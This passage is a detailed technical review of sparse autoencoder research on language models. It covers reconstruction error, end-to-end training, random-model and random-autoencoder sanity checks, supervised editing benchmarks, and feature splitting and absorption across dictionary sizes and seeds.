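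The linear map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the errors on held-out activations, and about half in a typical case. A linear prediction of the error's size explained 70% to 95% of the variance in size for most dictionaries. Shrinkage was not the main reason the map could predict the errors. A map that only restored lost length would produce predictions pointing the same way as the activations, but the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.5.

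As dictionaries grew wider at a fixed L0, the predictable part of the error shrank. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size in the middle layers, even across very different widths, but fell somewhat in some other layers. Smaller and larger dictionaries mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly.

Engels and colleagues then trained new autoencoders separately on the two parts of the error, choosing a case where the parts were about equally large. The autoencoder trained on the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the predictable part, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. These differences are in the direction expected if the remainder contained fewer missing features, but they are modest. Both parts of the error raised the language model's loss, each roughly in proportion to its size.

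To test whether the remainder came from the encoder choosing the wrong latents, the researchers kept the dictionary directions and replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best sparse combination. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the remainder almost unchanged. The evidence suggests that a better encoder would not remove the remainder, and that a wider dictionary would not remove it in the middle layers. It is still not known whether the remainder consists of nonlinear features, noise or something else.

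### Training on the model's output

If the problem is that squared error treats all directions alike, one remedy is to train on the change in the model's output instead, as Cunningham and colleagues had already proposed. Braun, Taylor and colleagues did this on GPT-2 small's residual stream in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). Two of them, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey, had worked on Conjecture's original 2022 report.

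Their end-to-end autoencoder has the same structure as an ordinary one. During training, its output replaces the activations, the frozen language model runs to the end, and the cost compares the resulting probabilities $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ with the original ones $\mathbf{y}$:

$$\text{cost}_{\text{e2e}} = \text{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}}, \mathbf{y}) + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

Nothing here requires the output to resemble the activations. The autoencoder could therefore reach the right answer by some route through the later layers that the model does not normally take. To discourage this, Braun and colleagues trained a second version with an extra term for the squared error in every later layer. If $\mathbf{a}_k$ is the normal activation vector in layer $k$ and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}_k$ is the one that follows from the autoencoder's output, the second cost is

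$$\text{cost}_{\text{e2e+ds}} = \text{cost}_{\text{e2e}} + \beta \sum_{k > l} \lVert \hat{\mathbf{a}}_k - \mathbf{a}_k \rVert^2$$

where $l$ is the layer with the autoencoder and "ds" stands for downstream. The sum leaves out layer $l$ itself, so the dictionary is still free to drop anything there that later layers don't use.

Each dictionary started with 46,080 latents and trained on about 400 million tokens of OpenWebText. The next table compares runs that raised the loss by similar amounts.

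| Layer | Training | L0 | Live latents | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ordinary | 74 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| | end-to-end | 33 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| | end-to-end, downstream | 36 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | ordinary | 69 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| | end-to-end | 28 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| | end-to-end, downstream | 37 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | ordinary | 163 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| | end-to-end | 62 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
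| | end-to-end, downstream | 70 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

At a similar loss, the end-to-end dictionaries needed at most about half as many active latents as the ordinary ones, and fewer latents overall. The layer 10 comparison slightly favors the end-to-end dictionaries, because the ordinary dictionary raised the loss less. At equal L0 in layer 6, both end-to-end versions raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary one. Much of what an ordinary dictionary represents therefore contributes little to GPT-2's predictions.

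Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, because every step runs the rest of the language model. Neither a wider dictionary nor twice as much data noticeably improved the ordinary version, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

More seriously, the plain end-to-end version produced later-layer activations that were far from the normal ones, as Braun and his co-authors had feared, and a second random seed gave quite different latents. A dictionary that reproduces the output by an unusual route does little to explain how the model normally works. The downstream version largely fixed both problems. In the last few layers its squared error was almost the same as the ordinary dictionary's, and its latents were similar across seeds. Its latents also scored no lower on automated interpretability than ordinary latents at a similar L0.

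Any method trained on a measure will tend to do well on it, so the lower loss is weaker evidence for an end-to-end dictionary than it would be for an ordinary one. Braun and colleagues replied that explaining the model's performance is the actual goal, so it is reasonable to optimise for it. In a more independent test, Lee and Heimersheim pushed GPT-2's layer 6 activations along the directions of single latents that were inactive in the passage, and measured the change in the predictions. If end-to-end training finds the directions that matter most, pushes along its latents should have had the largest effect.

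At an L0 of about 30, latents from the plain end-to-end dictionary had the least effect of the three kinds. Those from the downstream version had less effect than ordinary ones for short pushes and about the same for long ones. Lee and Heimersheim suspected that end-to-end latents point more evenly in all directions, including ones to which GPT-2 is less sensitive. They also cautioned that comparing dictionaries at equal L0 may be unfair, because an end-to-end dictionary explains more with the same number of latents. Adding a latent where it doesn't belong is also a different test from removing one that is already present. The result therefore casts doubt on the claim about individual directions but does not overturn the gains in loss.

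### Reconstruction in 2025 and 2026

Dictionaries with newer training methods and architectures reconstruct much better than A/1 did. But Engels and colleagues measured the persistent reconstruction error in TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries, so the ReLU and the L1 penalty were not its only causes.

Recent theoretical work also suggests that a better reconstruction may not mean a more accurate dictionary. At the ICLR 2026 conference, Cui, Zhang and colleagues analyzed mathematically when a sparse autoencoder recovers the features that generated its data, assuming that activations are linear mixtures of features in superposition. They found that standard autoencoders generally fail unless the true features are extremely sparse. Some features come out too weak, and others vanish. They proposed weighting parts of the reconstruction differently, and derived a rule for choosing the weights that improves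 recovery.

How much this matters for GPT-2 or Pythia depends on how sparse their features are, which nobody knows. A plain autoencoder recovered almost every direction in Conjecture's artificial data, which may have been sparse enough to avoid the problem.

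## Interpretability scores checked against random models and known answers

Dictionaries vary widely in how well they reconstruct activations, but every group that trained one on a small language model found latents it could describe. Those latents might reflect only patterns in the text. If an untrained model yields latents that are just as readable, their readability must come from the text or from the scoring method.

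### Anthropic's shuffled model

Bricken and colleagues ran this check in their original paper. They randomly shuffled the entries within each weight matrix of the one-layer transformer behind A/1, which kept the values but destroyed the arrangement learned in training. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations and scored its latents.

On the automated activation test, latents from the shuffled model had a higher median score than those from the real model. Many of them fired on a single token, such as "span", "file", "nature" or a full stop. The shuffled model still gives every token a fixed vector, so its activations on "span" all resemble one another and an autoencoder can devote a latent to them. To explain and score that latent, Claude only has to write that it fires on "span" and then look for the word.

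The choice of examples made this even easier. Of the 60 passages on which Claude predicted activations, 20 contained the tokens that activated the latent most strongly, but in other contexts. If a latent fires on "the" only in mathematical writing, an explanation that mentions only "the" will do badly on these passages. If it fires on every "the", there are no such exceptions for Claude to get wrong.

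Bricken and colleagues labelled a latent "single token" if the same token had the highest activation in all 20 examples from its top interval. The shuffled model had more of these latents than A/1, and they were purer, firing on the same token even at their weakest. Among the other latents, A/1's scored higher for interpretability than the shuffled model's, which scored about as well as polysemantic neurons. The shuffled model's other latents fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX, code and other recognisable kinds of text, and the researchers could not find interpretations that made much sense.

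Human raters also scored the real model's latents higher. The shuffled model's latents formed one cluster at zero and another above it, and even the upper cluster scored below A/1's latents. This is partly because 3 of the rubric's 14 points depend on whether the tokens a latent promotes fit its interpretation. A shuffled latent gets none of those points, so it can score at most 11 however clear its inputs are. The median for A/1 was 12.

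The next-token test separated the models most clearly. Claude's accuracy was 74% for A/1's latents and 50%, the same as guessing, for the shuffled model's. This result was almost inevitable because the shuffled model's output weights were random. But it confirms that accuracy on this test falls to chance when a model has learned nothing, which isn't true of the activation test.

Bricken and colleagues concluded that training creates richer structure in the activations than the distribution of tokens alone would. Their evidence supports this for latents that respond to more than one token. But the main text presents the automated activation scores as evidence that the typical latent is interpretable, while the shuffled model's higher median appears only in an appendix.

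### Random Pythia models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on much deeper networks. (Their paper first appeared as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.) They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained TopK autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each:

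- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at initialisation, before any training;
- a model whose weights are all random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix;
- a similar random model that keeps the trained token vectors and output matrix;
- a control that keeps all the trained weights but gives each token a new random vector every time it occurs.

Each dictionary had 64 latents per dimension of the stream, with 32 latents active on each token across the whole dictionary, and was trained on 100 million tokens. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote explanations for 100 latents from each dictionary. In a test called fuzzing, the same model then read passages with some tokens highlighted and judged from the explanation whether the latent fires on those tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly highlighted example above an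 incorrectly highlighted one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In Pythia-6.9B, the interpretability scores for the trained and random models overlapped. The control, a trained network that received noise, scored close to chance, and Llama could not explain its latents. The latents from a random network that received ordinary text looked interpretable. The random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Training on a billion tokens gave similar results in the models where the researchers tried it.

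Heap and colleagues also trained a dictionary on Pythia-1B with only two latents per dimension and four active on each token. It reconstructed the activations clearly less well, but its interpretability scores were similar.

In Anthropic's 2023 paper, automated next-token scores distinguished well between trained and random one-layer models, but activation scores were higher for the shuffled model than for the trained one. Heap and colleagues cite the paper as finding that automated scores distinguish well between the two, so their results are closer to Anthropic's than they suggest.

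### What a trained model adds

Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, across its strongest examples. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that spreads its activation evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

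The entropy of the tokens a latent fires on also helps explain the scores. In the random models, latents that fired on many different tokens tended to have poor explanations. Some latents in the trained model fired on many tokens but were still easy to explain, as one would expect if the model had learned to group words by meaning.

In one of the paper's examples, a latent in layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B at initialisation fires on "trainers", whether the word refers to people at a tennis club, equipment for simulating medical tasks, or running shoes. In the trained model, by contrast, a latent in layer 8 fires on "Development" and "Authority" in phrases about economic development. The trained model also has simple latents, including one in its first layer that fires mainly on "security".

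One could defend the autoencoder by saying that a random network still does something to its input, and that a dictionary may describe this accurately. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. Suppose the input is a sparse combination of directions, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z} + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is mostly zeros and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is a little noise. Multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives

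$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z} + W\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse coefficients in $\mathbf{z}$ are the same, so an autoencoder could find much the same latents after a random layer as before it. A random nonlinear layer may even add sparse structure, since word vectors became easier to encode sparsely after passing through one. Heap and colleagues did not establish whether random versions of Pythia mainly preserve the sparse structure of text or create more of it.

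Language may also be an especially easy case. Most words are rare, so a list of which words are present is already sparse, and words usually correspond to concepts. Neither is necessarily true of chess, where a useful concept such as a fork may not be rare. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess transformers in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

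### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. They worked mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. In one baseline, the decoder was random and stayed fixed during training. In another, the encoder was random and only its thresholds were trained. In a third, the decoder was trained, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

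The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160. The probing test picks the single latent that best separates two kinds of text, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a classifier on it. The editing test swaps latents between texts so that, for example, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there.

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
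|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder close to random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The interpretability test had GPT-4o-mini describe each latent, then use the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate it. Half of the passages did, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-4o-mini was right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the one whose decoder stayed close to its random initialization.

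In most of Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests, fully trained autoencoders did better than the baselines, although they conclude that the baselines "match" fully trained autoencoders. Across two language models and several layers and designs, the fully trained version explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. It was also significantly better at probing in 21 and at editing in 20, even though there were only three training runs of each kind.

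The baseline that did best is also much less random than it sounds. Suppose its starting direction is $\mathbf{r}$ and a useful feature lies along $\mathbf{t}$, at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. The constraint allows the decoder to learn

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{t}$$

This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The encoder, which determines when the latent fires, is unconstrained. It is therefore not very surprising that these latents were nearly as interpretable as ordinary ones.

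Randomising the encoder is a harder test of the latents' meanings, because it fixes in advance what each latent responds to. Only about 30% of the resulting latents scored above 0.7 for interpretability, so the automated score can detect a bad dictionary when the latents are close to arbitrary. Probing is less reliable. Among 73,728 random latents, a few are bound to correlate with almost any topic, which explains how a random encoder could score 0.64 on probing.

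Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. They used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and L0. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. When all the features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and three other designs recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common features.

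Conjecture's early success on artificial data, which seems to contradict this, came from a far easier test. According to Heap and colleagues, that test had 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at once. Korznikov's data has four times as many active features in fewer than half as many dimensions. Real activations may be less crowded than Korznikov's data. Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small, for example, use at most 71 latents in 768 dimensions, although nobody knows how many features are active. TopK's advantage also disappeared on Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the fully trained one.

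### Editing names with known directions

Random baselines can't show which latents an autoencoder should have found. For that, researchers need a task whose important variables they already know. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used indirect object identification, in which GPT-2 small reads a sentence with two names and has to predict the recipient's. Earlier research had found that the attention heads used for this task track the recipient's name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

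Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary directly from these three variables. The direction for Mary as recipient is the average activation over prompts where Mary is the recipient, minus the average over all prompts:

$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x} \mid \text{recipient is Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]$$

The other two variables vary independently of the recipient, so their effects average out. Adding the three relevant directions to the overall average approximates the activation for any prompt. To change the recipient from Mary to Tom, the researchers subtract one direction and add another:

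$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{u}_{\text{Mary}} + \mathbf{u}_{\text{Tom}}$$

They compared the result with the effect of inserting the real activations from a prompt about Tom. In the first version of the study, released under the same title (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024), the two methods led to the same next token more than 80% of the time.

To edit an activation with an autoencoder, the researchers searched for a small set of latents to remove from the original activation or add from the target one, bringing the original as close as possible to the target. The latents did not have to correspond to names or positions, or be interpretable. The researchers also measured how much of the original activation each edit removed, because replacing everything would work without separating the variables.

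Some autoencoders were trained on the task's own prompts and others on OpenWebText. In the 2024 version, which used ordinary ReLU autoencoders, those trained on the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient, but they needed more latents than the supervised dictionary. Those trained on OpenWebText often needed 32 or more latents to have a clear effect, and sometimes removed almost all of the original activation. They did about as well as an autoencoder trained on the task with random, frozen decoder directions.

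That is a poor result for general-purpose dictionaries, the kind researchers had been releasing. It may partly reflect these particular dictionaries, which Makelov and colleagues had not tuned thoroughly. Most recovered between 40% and 90% of the loss relative to mean ablation.

The 2025 version is more positive because it adds Gated and TopK autoencoders. With edits to only two latents, these were competitive with the supervised dictionary, while ordinary autoencoders were still markedly worse. But the researchers trained the new designs only on the task's prompts and set TopK to use three latents per activation, matching the number of variables, which someone studying ordinary text would not know in advance. A random, frozen decoder did significantly worse than a trained one here too, so learned directions clearly matter, at least in this test.

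Interpretability was much less of a problem than control. Makelov and colleagues matched latents to descriptions such as "the recipient is Mary" and scored each match by combining precision $P$, the share of a latent's activations that fit the description, with recall $R$, the share of fitting prompts on which it fires:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A latent with a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.67 would score 0.73. Many latents scored above 0.8, including some from dictionaries trained on OpenWebText. Those dictionaries evidently contained latents that tracked the right variables, but editing a few of these latents was not enough to change the model's answer.

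Comparison with the known answer also showed that the autoencoders had missed features, which inspecting only the latents they found would not have revealed. One attention head uses both the recipient's name and the repeated name, and removing either from its input has a similar effect on the model's prediction. Across a wide range of settings, autoencoders trained there found many latents for individual recipients but few for individual repeated names. The recipient directions were slightly longer than the repeated-name directions, and when the researchers shortened them, the autoencoders found more latents for repeated names.

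*SAGE* (2024) later applied similar tests to residual-stream dictionaries for GPT-2 small. A supervised dictionary scored above 0.95, where 1 is best, both for preserving the model's performance and for capturing the information it needs. An autoencoder with about 128,000 latents did better than one with about 32,000, but both did worse than the supervised dictionary.

### Separating countries from continents

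Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tested whether one set of a dictionary's latents holds the country a city is in and another holds its continent. They used four dictionaries that other researchers had released, which were Bloom's, OpenAI's TopK dictionary, and two end-to-end ones from Braun and colleagues.

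Chaudhary and Geiger used 40 single-token cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small could name after seeing five examples. For a pair such as Paris and Tokyo, they set some of the latents active on "Paris" to their values on "Tokyo". If those latents hold only the country, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still in Europe. They used an optimisation procedure to learn which latents to swap from 70% of the 1,600 possible pairs, and kept 20% for the final test.

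For comparison, they applied the same procedure to the individual coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons. They also trained a supervised method, distributed alignment search, which rotates the stream to find the best directions for the task. The table shows the results of trying to change only the country. The last column shows how much of the model's knowledge of the cities remained when it ran on the reconstructions without swaps.

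| Layer | Units | Country changed correctly | Continent preserved | Average | Knowledge after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinates | 96% | 46% | 71% | 100% |
| | Supervised directions | 94% | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| | OpenAI | 95% | 51% | 73% | 95% |
| | Bloom | 49% | 36% | 43% | 56% |
| | End-to-end | 84% | 24% | 54% | 67% |
| | End-to-end, downstream | 86% | 33% | 59% | 1% |
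| 5 | Coordinates | 97% | 49% | 73% | 100% |
| | Supervised directions | 98% | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| | OpenAI | 88% | 53% | 70% | 88% |
| | Bloom | 79% | 48% | 64% | 77% |
| | End-to-end | 66% | 22% | 44% | 83% |
| | End-to-end, downstream | 66% | 22% | 44% | 84% |

OpenAI's dictionary did about as well as the raw coordinates, and the other three did worse. The supervised directions reached 94%, so GPT-2 small represents the two facts separately, and a dictionary with the right directions could have distinguished them.

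The averages make the weaker results look better than they are. Leaving the intact model alone would score at least 50%, because it would preserve every continent while changing no countries. Swapping coordinates did better mainly because it replaced almost everything. At layer 1 it set 89% of the stream to the second city's values, which changed the country but usually seems to have changed the continent too. OpenAI's results follow much the same pattern, so although the dictionary matched the coordinates, it hardly separated the two facts.

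Poor reconstruction explains part of Bloom's result, particularly at layer 1, where the model lost nearly half its knowledge before any swap. It can't explain OpenAI's result, since that dictionary preserved 95% of the knowledge there. The test is narrow, covering only 40 cities and two closely related facts. The training and test pairs drew on the same cities, which, if anything, should have made the test easier for the dictionaries.

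### The model, the text and the scoring method

A latent that fires on "trainers" or "span" describes the text, and any network that gives each token a fixed vector can produce one, even if it has learned nothing from training. Such latents may still describe the activations correctly, and a trained model may well use them. But finding many of them, even in several models, is weak evidence that a dictionary has uncovered the model's own concepts.

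Automated scores depend heavily on which passages the scorer sees, how many latents respond to a single token, and how hard the judging task is. Even the gap between latents and neurons may partly reflect how often they fire. In Bricken and colleagues' random scoring examples, an average of 88% of a latent's activations were zero, compared with 54% of a neuron's. A unit that is usually off gives the scorer fewer chances to be wrong about what activates it. This is a reason not to treat a high automated score as a measure of understanding, though the human ratings still have value because neurons that respond to unrelated topics are hard to describe.

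The latents' effects on output are the best evidence about the model. Claude's 74% accuracy on next tokens was equivalent to knowing the answer 48% of the time and guessing otherwise. The typical latent in A/1 therefore has a real and partly predictable role in the model, although an explanation based mainly on what activates it describes that role only roughly. The latents that fire on many different tokens and have good explanations also appear to depend on training. Nobody has measured what share of the latents in the GPT-2 small or Pythia dictionaries meet both conditions.

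### Whether early scores predicted usefulness

The early measures only loosely predicted how useful a dictionary would be. In the city test, OpenAI's dictionary had the lowest reconstruction error and the best result. But at layer 1, Bloom's dictionary had about a quarter of the error of the end-to-end dictionaries and separated the facts less well. Makelov and colleagues found that ordinary autoencoders trained on the task reconstructed its activations well but gave poor control over the answer. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, holding the decoder even closer to its random starting values cut the variance explained from 79% to 69% but lowered the editing score only from 0.73 to 0.68.

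Karvonen and colleagues built *SAEBench* to test dictionaries on more than reconstruction and sparsity. It includes automated interpretability, probing, removing knowledge from a model, removing misleading correlations from a classifier, and editing facts about cities and other entities. This is clearly better than relying on one score, but the tests are still proxies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) requires that a test give stable scores when repeated on the same dictionary with different random seeds, and that its scores track true quality on artificial data whose features are known. Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines are a useful third check, because if a dictionary can't clearly outscore them, its score isn't the result of learning better latents.

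Sparse autoencoders often gave disappointing results on practical tasks in 2025. Korznikov and colleagues cite *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues, which found that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders at steering language models, which means changing their activations to influence what they write. They also cite a report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Nanda, which presented negative results on downstream tasks and announced that the team was making sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

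## Comparisons across dictionary sizes and random seeds

Training a second dictionary on the same language model, with more latents or just a different random seed, produces a somewhat different set of latents. A phrase like "the Arabic-script latent" refers to something in the model if the two sets differ only in detail, but it may refer only to a product of one training run if they differ a lot.

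### One base64 latent becomes three

In Anthropic's smallest dictionary, which has 512 latents, a single latent fires on all base64 text. In A/1, which has 4,096 latents, Bricken and colleagues found three latents that together cover the same text. One fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to further digits. The researchers attribute this difference to the tokenizer, which would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token.

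The researchers saw no obvious rule for the third latent until they noticed that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its strongest examples decoded to ordinary ASCII text, but the strongest examples of the other two latents contained no ASCII text. The dictionary with 16,384 latents has many more base64 latents.

Latents that fire in narrower contexts also promote a narrower range of words. A latent in the smallest dictionary fires on "the" in mathematical writing and promotes words like "denominator" and "theorem". In the 16,384-latent dictionary, one latent for "the" in machine learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier", while a latent for abstract algebra promotes "the quotient" and "the subgroup". Bricken and colleagues linked latents across dictionaries whenever their activations were similar enough. Some narrow latents were linked to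 several broad ones, so the links did not form a simple tree.

"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return some ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters. A small dictionary would have room for only one latent per cluster, so each latent would summarize several similar features. On this view, the exact number of latents matters little, and a larger dictionary gives a more detailed picture of the same features.

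The other reading is that the sparsity penalty rewards finer and finer divisions, whether or not the model makes them. Suppose a model represents "blue" and "square" along perpendicular directions, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$, each of length one, and the text mentions a blue square, so the activation vector is $\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{s}$. Two separate latents, each with an activation of 1, rebuild it at a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "blue square" latent also rebuilds it exactly:

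$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{s}}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad f = \sqrt{2}, \qquad \text{penalty} = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

With three colours and three shapes, giving each combination its own latent takes nine latents instead of six. A large enough dictionary will tend to learn the nine combinations, even if the model only represents colour and shape separately.

Bricken and colleagues had the same worry about their own results, because one of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts. But they suspected that the model really represents some of these combinations. Separate features for "the" and "physics" could only add their effects on the logits, whereas a combined feature can more precisely favour the nouns that follow "the" in physics. Latents would split as dictionaries grow under either reading, so a split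 doesn't show which is correct.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

The Pythia group's apostrophe latents all come from one dictionary, so they don't show a broad latent being replaced by narrower ones, although the way they divide contractions and possessives among themselves looks like the result of splitting. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. As dictionary size increased, L0 stayed between 35 and 44 while the squared error fell from 2.72 to 1.14.

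To find out what the extra latents contributed, they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. They call a latent novel if adding it improves the reconstruction, because it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. They call it a reconstruction latent if adding it makes the reconstruction worse, because it duplicates information that the smaller dictionary already represented.

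Testing every combination would take too long, so as a shortcut, a latent counted as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary. By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one dictionary (43%) were novel compared with the 768-latent dictionary. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it fires, the smaller dictionary's squared error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was only 0.29 higher.

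Reconstruction latents have to replace their counterparts. Leask and colleagues linked latents across the two dictionaries when their similarity exceeded the threshold, and swapped each linked group as a unit. They added the novel latents and then swapped the groups, moving step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. Both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

These results give some support to each reading. Larger dictionaries find features that smaller ones miss, so they do more than split existing features. But some reconstruction latents were similar to several latents in the smaller dictionary, as one would expect if the larger one had learned combinations like "blue square".

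Leask and colleagues tested the second possibility by training another sparse autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-latent dictionary. It had 2,304 "meta-latents", about four of them active for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The meta-latents for the Android operating system latent included ones for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

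Given only descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents resembled the latents of ordinary small dictionaries.

This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries share interpretable components. It is weaker evidence that the latents are only combinations of those components, because the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions. The multiple-choice test also used random latents as the other four options, and these are easy to rule out. Related latents may also have similar directions because they promote similar next tokens, as Bricken and colleagues had suggested.

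Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size yields a complete list of indivisible features, and advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. Bricken and colleagues would agree that the exact size matters little, but they had hoped the larger dictionaries were converging on something.

### When splitting leaves holes

Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied latents that track the first letter of a word, mostly in Gemma-2-2B. In one dictionary, the letter L had two latents, one for capitals and one for lower case. Once both are found, the role of each is clear, and together they cover the letter.

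The dictionaries also had a worse fault, which Chanin and colleagues call absorption, where a narrow latent fires in place of a broad one on some of the words the broad one should cover. One latent fired on words beginning with S and seemed reliable from its strongest examples. But it did not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. A separate latent for "short" fired instead.

The arithmetic is the same as for the blue square. On "short", the activation contains both a "starts with S" direction and a "short" direction. Two active latents would give a penalty of $2\lambda$, while one latent pointing along the sum of the two directions gives $1.41\lambda$. Since "short" always begins with S, the "short" latent can include the S direction without error. The "starts with S" latent can then switch off on "short", and the reconstruction is still perfect.

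Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a small artificial test with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then changed the data so that the second feature appeared only when the first did. With this data, the first latent fired on the first feature only when the second was absent, and the second latent's direction was a mixture of both features.

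In Gemma, the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of first-letter information. Removing the latent made the model much worse at naming the first letter of "short". Removing only the part of the latent outside the S direction had no significant effect.

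They then measured how common this is. They looked for words whose first letter a simple classifier could read from the activations but on which no relevant latent activated, and checked whether one other latent supplied the information. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested, including some they trained on smaller models, and with both L1 and TopK autoencoders. It became more common as dictionaries grew wider or sparser, so when a wider dictionary is trained to capture more features, its broad latents may fail to activate on more of the inputs they should cover. First letters are an extreme case, because each word has exactly one, but many other concepts also form hierarchies.

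Absorption matters for reproductions because people usually name a latent from its strongest examples, which don't show the cases it misses. A/1's Arabic-script latent may have the same problem, since another latent fires in its place on the prefix "al-", but only a removal test like the one on "short" could confirm this.

### Two language models with different seeds

At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues trained a second one-layer transformer that differed from the first only in its random seed, then trained a dictionary on its activations. For each latent in A/1, a dictionary trained on the first model, they found the latent in the new dictionary whose activations on the same text correlated best with it. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the two models' neurons in the same way.

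The Arabic-script latent had a close counterpart, with an activation correlation of 0.91, but the correlation between their logit weights was only 0.23. The researchers attribute the gap to tokens that the model has already ruled out for other reasons, on which a latent's exact effect hardly matters. In the most extreme case, two latents for an abbreviated journal name had an activation correlation of 0.98 but negatively correlated logit weights. Both strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, and their other logit weights were noise.

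To measure effects that matter, the researchers multiplied each latent's activation on a token by its logit weight for the token that actually followed. Latents with similar activations were mostly similar on this measure too. This is reassuring, but some agreement was inevitable because the new measure includes the activation as a factor.

The gap between 0.72 for latents and 0.46 for neurons supports Anthropic's claim that latents carry over between models better than neurons. The shared text explains part of the gap, since single-token latents would have matches in almost any model. Latents also had 4,096 possible matches, compared with 512 for neurons. When a latent had no good match, the test couldn't show whether the two language models had learned different features or the two autoencoders had divided the same features differently.

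### The same activations with different seeds

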